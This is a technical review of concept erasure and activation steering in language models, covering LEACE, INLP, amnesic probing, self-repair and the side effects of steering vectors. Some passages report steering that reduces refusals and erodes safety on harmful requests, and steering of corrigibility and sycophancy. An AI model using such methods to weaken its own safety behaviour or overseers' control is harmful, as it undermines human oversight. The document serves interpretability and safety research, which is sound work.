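Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a constant guess does as well as any linear classifier if and only if all groups have the same average activation, which is why a probe learns nothing from groups with equal averages. Performance here is measured by expected loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to minimise. The theorem covers all convex losses, including the cross-entropy used to train most probes.

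One half of the proof covers the case where the two groups have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation, so its average output is the same for both groups. With a convex loss, variation around that average can only increase the expected loss, so a constant output does at least as well. The other half covers the case where the averages differ. Shifting the weights slightly along the difference then lowers the cross-entropy below that of the best constant output.

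For a concept with two values, removing one direction is enough to keep a linear classifier from detecting the concept, but only if that direction is exactly parallel to the difference between the true average activations for the two values. Any angle error leaves a gap between the averages that a linear classifier can use.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts correctly when texts with and without the concept have the same average. Suppose that along some direction all texts without the concept have the value 0, while three quarters of the texts with it have the value 1 and the rest have −3. Both averages are 0, but a text with the concept scores higher than one without it 75% of the time. A probe trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing from this direction, although a threshold at 0.5 would sort 87.5% of the texts correctly.

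The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole. In a collection of biographies, men and women may have the same average activations overall but different averages among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes removal over the whole dataset from removal within each group of the task, such as nurses. Similarly, an ablation that removes sentiment from a set of reviews in several languages may leave it readable in the French ones.

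Many transformations make the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance, and called it least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It has five steps:

1. Subtract the overall average activation $\mu$.
2. Whiten the result: rescale and rotate the space so that activations vary equally in all directions, without correlations.
3. Find the part of the whitened activation that lies in the directions correlated with the labels.
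4. Transform this part back to the original space.
5. Subtract it from the original activation.

For a concept with two values and a difference $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ between the averages, the steps reduce to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures the amount of the concept with the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the filter in the terms of Haufe and colleagues. The method then subtracts that amount along $\delta$, the pattern.

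In the example with averages at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the filter was proportional to (1, 2). For the activation (2, −0.5), LEACE measures the concept as 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1 and subtracts 1 from the first coordinate, which gives (1, −0.5). Ordinary ablation along the first coordinate gives (0, −0.5). Both methods make the group averages equal, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts, because that part is noise the two coordinates share.

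LEACE is also subject to sampling error. Researchers estimate $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ from labelled texts, so the group averages coincide exactly for those texts but only approximately for others. LEACE deletes the same single direction as ordinary ablation along the estimated $\delta$, so a new linear classifier can do exactly as well after either. With 1,000 texts per group in the example above, it again reaches 88%. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on far more data, about 4.2 million tokens, which was possible because an automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. Sycophancy has no such tagger, and Panickssery and colleagues worked with hundreds of pairs.

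### Removing one direction after another

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) describe an older approach, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project the classifier's weights out of all activations, and repeat on what is left until no linear classifier can predict the concept.

INLP needs many rounds partly because it projects out the classifier's weights rather than the difference in means. In the example above, projecting out the weights (1, 2) leaves 89% of the difference in means, which the next classifier can still use.

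Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings (vectors that each represent a single word) for 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP.

Each round of INLP removes at most one dimension for each value of the concept. Belrose and colleagues counted the dimensions removed from BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words and has 768-dimensional activations. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and classifiers still did slightly better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove the same tags.

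Projecting out the difference in means avoids most of these rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. Belrose and colleagues' theorem explains why a single projection can be enough.

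INLP can also make a model depend on a concept that it did not use before. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) examined a case that should be easy, in which the concept's own features are enough to classify every text correctly. A probe trained to maximize the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest texts will still give weight to another property if that property is correlated with the concept among those texts. Kumar and colleagues proved that the first projection can then mix the concept with the other property, and that later projections can't separate them. After enough rounds, INLP can delete everything in the activations.

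To test this, they trained classifiers on texts in which the concept always had the same value, so it could not help the classifiers predict the labels. Removing the concept should therefore have had no effect on them. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". INLP reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the task labels in the texts used for the removal.

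Stopping the removal earlier did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task in which the concept and the task label agreed in 80% of texts. At the round where accuracy started to fall, changing the concept in the text changed the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Using the difference in means would not prevent the direction from mixing the concept with a correlated property, because that property also shifts the averages.

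### Information that linear classifiers miss

A concept can be easy to detect even when no linear probe can find it. Suppose texts with the concept have the value 2 or −2 along some direction, equally often, and texts without it have values near 0. The averages are the same, but the absolute value shows whether the concept is present. A transformer's layers are nonlinear and could use such information. After INLP had removed gender from word embeddings, a small neural network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy.

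Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove this information as well. They train an encoder that turns an activation into a new representation, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from this representation and the concept's label. Training penalises rebuilding errors and any statistical dependence, linear or nonlinear, between the representation and the concept. The decoder receives the label separately, so the representation can leave out the concept but has to keep everything else.

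There is a proof that if the rebuilding is perfect and the representation is fully independent of the concept, no classifier can read the concept from the representation and no other information is lost. Real training meets neither condition exactly. The proof also assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the activation, and the failures Kumar and colleagues reported occurred where that kind of independence was missing.

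In practice, the method removes nearly all of the concept from some models' activations. Simai and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then trained classifiers to predict gender and profession from what remained. Gender accuracy was about 56%, roughly chance for that dataset, while profession accuracy was about 74%. The best earlier nonlinear method left profession accuracy at 56% to 61% for the same level of gender removal. With a small Llama model, gender accuracy was still about 63% after removal.

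The erased representation has its own format, so it can't directly replace an activation inside a model. To change a model's behaviour, Simai and colleagues instead decode the representation twice, once with the original concept value and once with a new one, and add the difference to the activation. This changes the concept's value rather than deleting it. They applied the method to the last layer's activations in Qwen2.5-7B and reduced the average toxicity score of its text from 0.163 to 0.074. Simple activation addition reduced the score to 0.076, with slightly less fluent text.

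A nonlinear probe can fail even when some of the information remains, since another kind of classifier might succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can stop every possible classifier from recovering the information without damaging the activations, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

### Later layers can restore the concept

Even a perfect ablation at one layer may not keep the concept out of later layers, because they can recompute it from other information. For example, removing negative sentiment from the layer 10 activations for a sentence about a bank robbery leaves the words "bank" and "robbery" available to layer 11.

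In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on all the layers after it. When they did this at one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Removal in the upper half of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

The pattern was different when the word was hidden and BERT had to guess it. After removal at the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42%. A likely reason is that a visible word's identity largely determines its part of speech, so later layers can recover the part of speech from it. They can't do this when the word is hidden. Some of the recovery may also come from nonlinear traces that INLP leaves behind.

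Belrose and colleagues propose erasing the concept at every layer as a remedy. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, and pass the altered activations on before fitting it at the second layer. Fitting all layers on the unaltered model and then applying all the erasures at once could fail, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers produce.

With this procedure, removing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Removing the information at a single layer of BERT changed predictions only mildly up to layer 8. Later layers restoring the information could explain the difference, but the two results come from different kinds of model.

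A model can also compensate for an ablation without restoring the concept itself. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they disabled one attention layer, another layer changed its output to make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

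Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect, which they call self-repair, for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the model's score for the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2 when researchers disable it, later components have made up the other 0.3.

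They found it in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text, but its size varied irregularly. For the same head, it could be absent on one token and larger than the original effect on another, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

Possibly 30% of self-repair came from normalisation, the step that rescales activations to a standard size before the model decodes them. Disabling a head usually makes the running sum shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. The same arithmetic applies to directional ablation. If the deleted component made up 10% of an activation's squared length, normalisation enlarges the rest by about 5%, including whatever is left of the concept. Some self-repair also came from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when it is missing.

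More recent work shows that layers adjust to each other even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their vectors. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

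If an ablation deletes something the next layer would have partly cancelled, the final effect will be smaller than the size of the deletion suggests. These experiments changed whole heads or layers, though, and it is less clear how strongly models compensate for losing a single concept direction. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing concept removal only on the final representations of image models, where no later transformer layer can compensate.

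### If nothing changes, was the concept unused?

Amnesic probing is Elazar and colleagues' version of the ablation test described earlier. They remove a property and measure how much worse the model predicts words. They count a loss as evidence of use only if removing the same number of random directions harms prediction less. If nothing changes, they conclude that the property contributes little.

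Their clearest negative result concerned phrase boundaries. A probe on BERT's last layer was 85% accurate at telling whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Word prediction accuracy was 94.0% before the researchers removed this information and 94.2% after. When they instead removed information about where phrases end, it was 94.3%.

At the last layer, this inference is fairly safe. Only the matrix that turns activations into word scores comes afterwards, so no later layer can rebuild the property or read it nonlinearly. For the same reason, the result is little evidence about the rest of the model, which may have used phrase boundaries earlier. Elazar and colleagues raised this possibility. When they repeated the removal at each layer with the target word hidden, removing phrase boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers, though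 the loss was small for the starts of phrases.

Their positive results had a different problem. Removing grammatical dependencies (relations between words, such as subject and object) reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but INLP had deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. One of these, mean projection, removes one difference in means for each value of the property. The table gives word prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.1 before any removal.

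| What they removed | Dependencies | Detailed part of speech | Basic part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, with mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

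With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT used the property. The more precise methods show that BERT used all three properties, but the original numbers greatly overstate how much. For dependencies, the loss shrinks from 87 points to between 7 and 15.

The precise methods removed almost all the linear information. After LEACE, a new probe identified dependencies with 14.3% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common type. Sampling error could explain the small difference. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the phrase-boundary experiments because they did not have access to the data.

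The choice of method also changed the layer where a property seemed to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, the damage was greatest at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP.

Researchers need to know whether a removal worked before they draw a conclusion from an unchanged behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures this with validation probes, trained on separate data from the probes used for the intervention. Completeness is how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended result, which for a removal is an equal probability for every value. If a probe for singular and plural still gives 90% to one of them, completeness is 0.2, and at 50% it is 1. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in a validation probe's output for some other property, scaled so that the largest possible change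 gives 0.

The authors tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". They intervened on the number of the subject and used the number of the nearer noun, "keys", to measure selectivity. At the last layer, the results for three linear methods were:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 |
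| RLACE | removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | changes the concept to its opposite | 1.00 | 0.72 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average, which doesn't prove that the information was still there. The authors had trained the validation probes only on ordinary activations, and every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the training data included nothing like an activation with the number removed. A probe that gave "singular" a probability of 83% for every sentence would get the same score, although its output would contain no information about the number. The authors think that this mismatch between the training data and the ablated activations probably explains the low scores. A new probe trained on the ablated activations would settle how much information is left.

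AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but instead of removing the directions, it pushes each activation to the other side of the decision boundary. At most strengths, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero, meaning it almost always chose the wrong verb form. INLP had smaller and less regular effects. Someone who had tried only INLP could have badly underestimated how much BERT relies on these directions.

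Changing a concept to its opposite can reveal that a model uses it even when the estimated direction is too imprecise for a clean removal, and the residue formula suggests one reason. To choose between "lock" and "locks", the model only has to give the right form the higher score, so a weak signal with the right sign may be enough. Ablation leaves a gap of $m\sin^2\theta$ along $v$, which keeps the original sign. If researchers instead mirror each activation around the average along $\hat v$, the gap along $v$ becomes $-m\cos 2\theta$. Its sign is reversed for any angle error below 45 degrees, and at 30 degrees the gap is $-0.5m$.

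*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to newer models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and reports perfect completeness for a new method, HDMI. It compares HDMI with AlterRep and two other methods that change a concept's value, but it does not test the removal methods INLP and RLACE, so the low completeness scores for removal still come only from BERT.

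## What else changes besides the target concept?

An imprecise direction misses part of the target concept, and it can also point partly towards other concepts. The intervention then changes those too.

### How much leaks into another concept

Let $u$ be the unit direction of a second concept, for example formality in a study of sentiment. The amount of formality in an activation is $u\cdot h$, and steering changes it to

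$$u\cdot h' = u\cdot h + \alpha\,(u\cdot\hat v).$$

If the cosine between $u$ and $\hat v$ is 0.2, a steering strength of 10 moves formality by 2.

For ablation, it helps to split the activation into its component along $u$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it. Ablation then gives

$$u\cdot h' = \bigl(1-(u\cdot\hat v)^2\bigr)(u\cdot h) \;-\; (u\cdot\hat v)(\hat v\cdot r).$$

In the first term, ablation removes a fraction $(u\cdot\hat v)^2$ of the component along $u$, which is 4% for a cosine of 0.2. The second term comes from everything else that lies along $\hat v$, including the target concept. Ablation subtracts this whole mixture along $\hat v$, so it also subtracts part of the sentiment from the formality. This term shrinks in proportion to the cosine rather than its square, so it is often the larger one when the overlap is small.

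Suppose that sentiment and formality have perpendicular directions $v$ and $u$, and that the estimate is an equal mix of the two, $\hat v = (v+u)/\sqrt2$. The angle error is 45 degrees. Raising sentiment by 4 takes a steering strength of 5.7, which also raises formality by 4. Ablation subtracts half the sum of the two amounts from each of them:

| Text | Sentiment and formality before | After ablation |
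|---|---|---|
| Positive, slightly formal | 6, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Neutral, slightly formal | 0, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Positive, very informal | 6, −6 | 6, −6 |

In the first text, ablation lowers formality by 4. Losing half of the text's original formality accounts for 1 of this, and the text's sentiment accounts for the other 3. The second text had no sentiment to remove, but ablation makes it slightly negative. In the third, the amounts of sentiment and formality cancel along $\hat v$, so ablation changes nothing and the text stays strongly positive.

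### Estimation error or real overlap?

The overlap between $\hat v$ and another concept has two sources. With $\hat v = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, w$ as before,

$$u\cdot\hat v = \cos\theta\,(u\cdot v) + \sin\theta\,(u\cdot w).$$

The first term is the overlap between the true concepts, and the second comes from the estimation error. Steering moves the target concept by $\alpha\cos\theta$, so for each unit of movement along $v$, the other concept moves by

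$$u\cdot v + \tan\theta\,(u\cdot w).$$

A perfect estimate would remove the second term but not the first. If toxic text is negative by nature, steering along even the true toxicity direction may make text more negative.

How much other concepts change depends as much on the kind of error as on the angle. At an angle error of 36 degrees, a confound exactly along $u$ moves formality by 0.73 for each unit of sentiment. If the same angle comes from sampling error in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, formality typically moves 64 times less, about 0.01. Sampling error slightly changes very many concepts, and it changes those that vary a lot between texts more than others.

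Experiments on image models show how large the effect of a confound can be. For *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew and colleagues estimated directions for 39 attributes of faces, deleted one direction at a time, and measured how much accuracy a classifier of the person's sex lost on faces *without* the attribute. They call this loss collateral damage. The table shows averages for the image model DINOv2. Detection is the probability that a face with the attribute scores higher along the direction than a face without it.

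| Direction from | Detection | Highest cosine with another attribute's direction | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Support vector machine probe | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| SAE features weighted by detection | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Many facial attributes, such as beards, correlate with sex, so the difference in means between faces with and without a beard also contains the difference between men and women. Probes can give less weight to such a shared component. Some of the damage may also come from the ablation itself, which sets the component along the direction to zero rather than to its average for faces without the attribute.

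The difference in means did much better when its data had no such confound. Zaigrajew and colleagues used pairs of images that were identical except for a watermark that lowered a classifier's accuracy. For two combinations of image classes, deleting the difference in means recovered 89% and 81% of the lost accuracy, compared with 61% and 31% for the support vector machine. Collateral damage was below 0.1 points for both methods. The two tests used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that most of the 15 points came from the contrast between the two sets of faces rather than from true overlap. They also show that a direction may have few side effects because it removes less of the concept.

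In the last row of the table, the directions for different attributes were practically identical, yet deleting them did almost no harm. A high cosine between two estimated directions matters for a task only if the task depends on what those directions share.

### Side effects in language models

Steering vectors for ordinary properties of text can be fairly selective. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models wrote summaries. They computed difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, using 100 pairs of texts for each vector, and measured all four properties in the summaries. Steering mostly changed only the target property, except that the toxicity vector also made summaries more negative.

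Steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity, even though the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. One reason may be that toxicity hardly appeared in the summaries until the steering strength reached about 2, probably because of the models' safety training. A small shift along the toxicity direction could therefore have gone unnoticed. Strong steering also had an effect that none of the four measures covered, which was that models steered towards positive sentiment sometimes added good news that was not in the source text.

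Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for side effects among safety-related behaviours. They applied five methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, mainly to reduce bias or hallucination, and used 17 datasets to measure the results. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square change over the $N$ datasets that the intervention did not target:

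$$E = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_d \bigl(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\bigr)^2}.$$

If one of 16 datasets changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, $E$ is 5 points. Random variation in the scores also raises $E$, because squared changes can't cancel.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. In the worst case, a social behaviour score worsened by 76%. Average entanglement for these groups exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in the other models, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. General damage to the models would probably have lowered reasoning scores too, so it does not easily explain this pattern.

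The side effects were hard to predict from the meaning of the target. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning. The balance between benefit and side effects also depended on the target. With difference-in-means ablation, the ratio of improvement on the target to entanglement was between 5.2 and 6.8 for bias, but between −0.66 and 0.49 for hallucination. The ratio was negative for Gemma because its hallucination got worse.

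A test can also miss a side effect because its questions are too easy. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour on prompts unlike those used to compute the vector. Goyal and Daumé made four models less likely to refuse harmless requests and checked whether the models stayed safe on harmful ones. With difference-in-means vectors, scores fell by an average of about 2 points on a general knowledge test and 2.5 points on the safety measure. On those unfamiliar prompts, the safety score fell by 19 points, even though the data used to compute the vectors included examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep.

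Part of the gap may be a ceiling effect. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the safety score fell from 97% to 93% under ordinary conditions and from 55% to 27% under shifted ones. If the model's margins on individual prompts follow a normal distribution, the same change in margin that lowers the score from 97% to 93% would lower it from 55% to about 39%. So a bit more than half of the larger drop could come from the same change acting on prompts closer to the model's decision threshold.

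### Can the cosine predict side effects?

According to the leakage formula, researchers could predict side effects by computing cosines in advance. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found support for this for one side effect, the change in a model's safety on harmful requests. They steered six models towards various traits. In five models, the steering vector's cosine with a direction linked to refusing harmful requests explained at least 85% of the variance in how much safety changed. In the sixth and smallest model, it explained 2%.

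The researchers then removed the overlapping component from each vector. This should have eliminated the side effect if leakage along that one direction were the whole cause, but the side effect shrank by only 11% in the smallest model and by 15% to 25% in the others. The researchers suggest that safety behaviour depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the deleted component. The first possibility would also explain the strong correlation, because a vector that overlaps with one of these directions probably overlaps with the others.

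A broader test found a much weaker relationship. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility, at seven depths in each of four models. Each vector's length was 20% of that of a typical activation at the same depth. Raj steered with each behaviour's vector and measured the other six behaviours, which gave 1,176 transfers from one behaviour to another.

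The signed cosine between two vectors predicted the signed transfer only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29 (p ≈ 0.0002), though the association appeared in all four models. The absolute cosine did not predict the size of the transfer (correlation 0.04, indistinguishable from zero). A positive cosine therefore makes it somewhat more likely that steering one behaviour will increase the other, but a cosine near zero does not ensure that the effect will be small.

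Some of this weakness may come from pooling the data across depths. The average size of the transfer was about 3.6 percentage points at one depth and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the others, so pooling could hide a relationship that exists within each depth. The cosines also compare estimated directions, so an error that both estimates share can raise the cosine. If two vectors from multiple-choice questions each have a component of 0.39 along the same answer-letter direction, as in the experiment of Gao and colleagues, this alone adds 0.15 to their cosine.

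Different behaviours may also respond differently to the same shift. Li, Fastowski and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing many vectors' effects on a single behaviour in one model at a time.

### Why vector arithmetic is only a local guide

The leakage formula gives the change in an activation exactly, but behaviour depends on what later layers do with that activation. Let $f(h)$ be the model's score for some behaviour, such as the log-odds of a formal answer. For a small enough $\alpha$,

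$$f(h+\alpha\hat v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, g\cdot\hat v + \tfrac12\alpha^2\,\hat v^\top H\hat v .$$

The gradient $g$ is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how $g$ changes as the activation moves. Predicting the change in behaviour from $u\cdot\hat v$ assumes that $g$ points along $u$ and that $H$ is negligible.

The first assumption can fail even in a linear model. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, a signal appears along (1, 0), but the best weights for reading it are proportional to (1, 2). Steering by $\alpha$ along (0, 1) moves the activation perpendicular to the signal's direction, so the cosine predicts no leakage. But if a layer reads the signal with weights (1, 2), its reading changes by $2\alpha$.

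The second assumption becomes less accurate as the steering strength grows, because the $H$ term increases with $\alpha^2$. Suppose a neuron in a later layer responds only when the amount along some direction exceeds 10. If an activation starts at 7, steering by 2 has no effect on the neuron, but steering by 5 switches it on. A test using only the smaller strength would miss this effect. The gradient also depends on the starting activation, so the same vector can have different side effects on different prompts.

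### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) examines how far the response can depart from this linear picture. Two common assumptions about linear features are that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt used gradient descent to look for counterexamples in ordinary language models.

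In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and not towards the other three. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third one. The quadratic term above allows this in principle, because for two vectors $a$ and $b$ it contains the product $a^\top H b$, which appears only when researchers add both.

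One objection is that Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, and an optimiser with thousands of coordinates to adjust may find combinations that would almost never occur in a difference in means. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, that trained vectors often steer better and damage the text less, and that anyone who considers some vectors more natural should define "natural".

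However, much of the evidence shows difference-in-means vectors working roughly as the linear picture predicts. In the summarisation study, average sentiment rose steadily with steering strength. Raj chose the best usable strength for each behaviour on one set of questions and tested it on another. Across 109 such settings, the average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

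The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Steering experiments show that many vectors affect their target consistently over a moderate range of strengths, but not that they have no other effects or keep the same effect outside that range. Hewitt's experiments show that models *can* respond to one direction in completely different ways, but not how often this happens with directions that nobody optimised for it. Hewitt accepts that additive steering works well and that some directions may be truly linear. But the experiments show that the result at one strength doesn't prove what a direction means at every strength. Researchers also can't assume that two vectors tested separately are safe to combine.

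### Directions that act through dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the expected effect through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes this problem for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output as

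$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 .$$

Only the third unit transmits the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is strongly connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and researchers copy in the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with input 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if they had replaced the third unit, even though the third unit is unchanged. This happens because the first unit's value differs between the two runs, and copying the component adds half of that difference to the second unit, which changes the output.

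Directional ablation has the same problem. Removing the component along this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. A researcher would conclude that the network depends entirely on this direction, although the network normally sends its signal through a unit the ablation did not change. The output falls because the ablation subtracts half of the disconnected unit's value from the dormant unit, which is the second term of the leakage formula.

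Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, then repeating the patch with only the first part. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch may have relied on a dormant pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects correct explanations. They apply it to the third unit's own direction, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as the right answer. The part of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it produces only 20% of the original effect. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction will often include some of that variation. They regard such cases as facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions.

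Their counterexample depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length, though. If one rescales it to length 1, as the definition of patching a subspace requires, the effect returns to 100%. But the same happens for the suspicious direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and without rescaling that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions in this small network. The test may work better in real models, where a layer's output has many dimensions.

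The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John hands some milk to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". Patching one learned direction in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole output increased it by 8%. Wu and colleagues note that patching single directions in these layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. But a direction can shift a model's preference considerably without changing its final answer.

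Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the tiny network, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4, patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4, and patching the third unit raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, which is the effect of replacing the whole activation.

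Training methods that reward a larger effect tend to find directions that change the output more than replacing the entire activation does. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz used such a method to train a sentiment direction at the last activation before the output. Patching it changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as the full replacement. When they changed only the training objective, so that the direction had to match the effect of the full replacement, most of the excess disappeared. This doesn't settle whether a dormant pathway was involved in GPT-2, but a large effect from a learned direction is not by itself evidence that the direction isolates the concept. The difference in means doesn't have this bias, because it is calculated without using the effect of the intervention.

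## Why does stronger negative steering damage the model?

When negative steering barely changes a model's behaviour, researchers often increase the steering strength. If the steering direction matches the concept poorly, most of that increase shifts the model's activations along directions unrelated to the concept.

### The price of a poor direction

Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of a concept along the true direction $v$, and researchers try to cancel it by subtracting $\alpha\hat v$. With $\hat v = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, w$ as before, they add

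$$-\alpha\hat v = -\alpha\cos\theta\, v - \alpha\sin\theta\, w .$$

Only the first part acts on the concept. It cancels $a$ when

$$\alpha = \frac{a}{\cos\theta},$$

and at that strength the second part has length

$$\alpha\sin\theta = a\tan\theta .$$

At a cosine of 0.8, cancelling the concept takes a push of $1.25a$ and adds a disturbance of $0.75a$. At a cosine of 0.4, the push is $2.5a$ and the disturbance is $2.3a$, more than twice the size of the concept component.

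Ablation has the opposite problem, because a poor direction makes it weak rather than destructive.

| Cosine | Push that cancels the concept | Disturbance from that push | Concept left by ablation | Disturbance from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.02a | 0.20a | 0.04a | 0.20a |
| 0.8 | 1.25a | 0.75a | 0.36a | 0.48a |
| 0.6 | 1.67a | 1.33a | 0.64a | 0.48a |
| 0.4 | 2.5a | 2.3a | 0.84a | 0.37a |
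| 0.2 | 5a | 4.9a | 0.96a | 0.20a |

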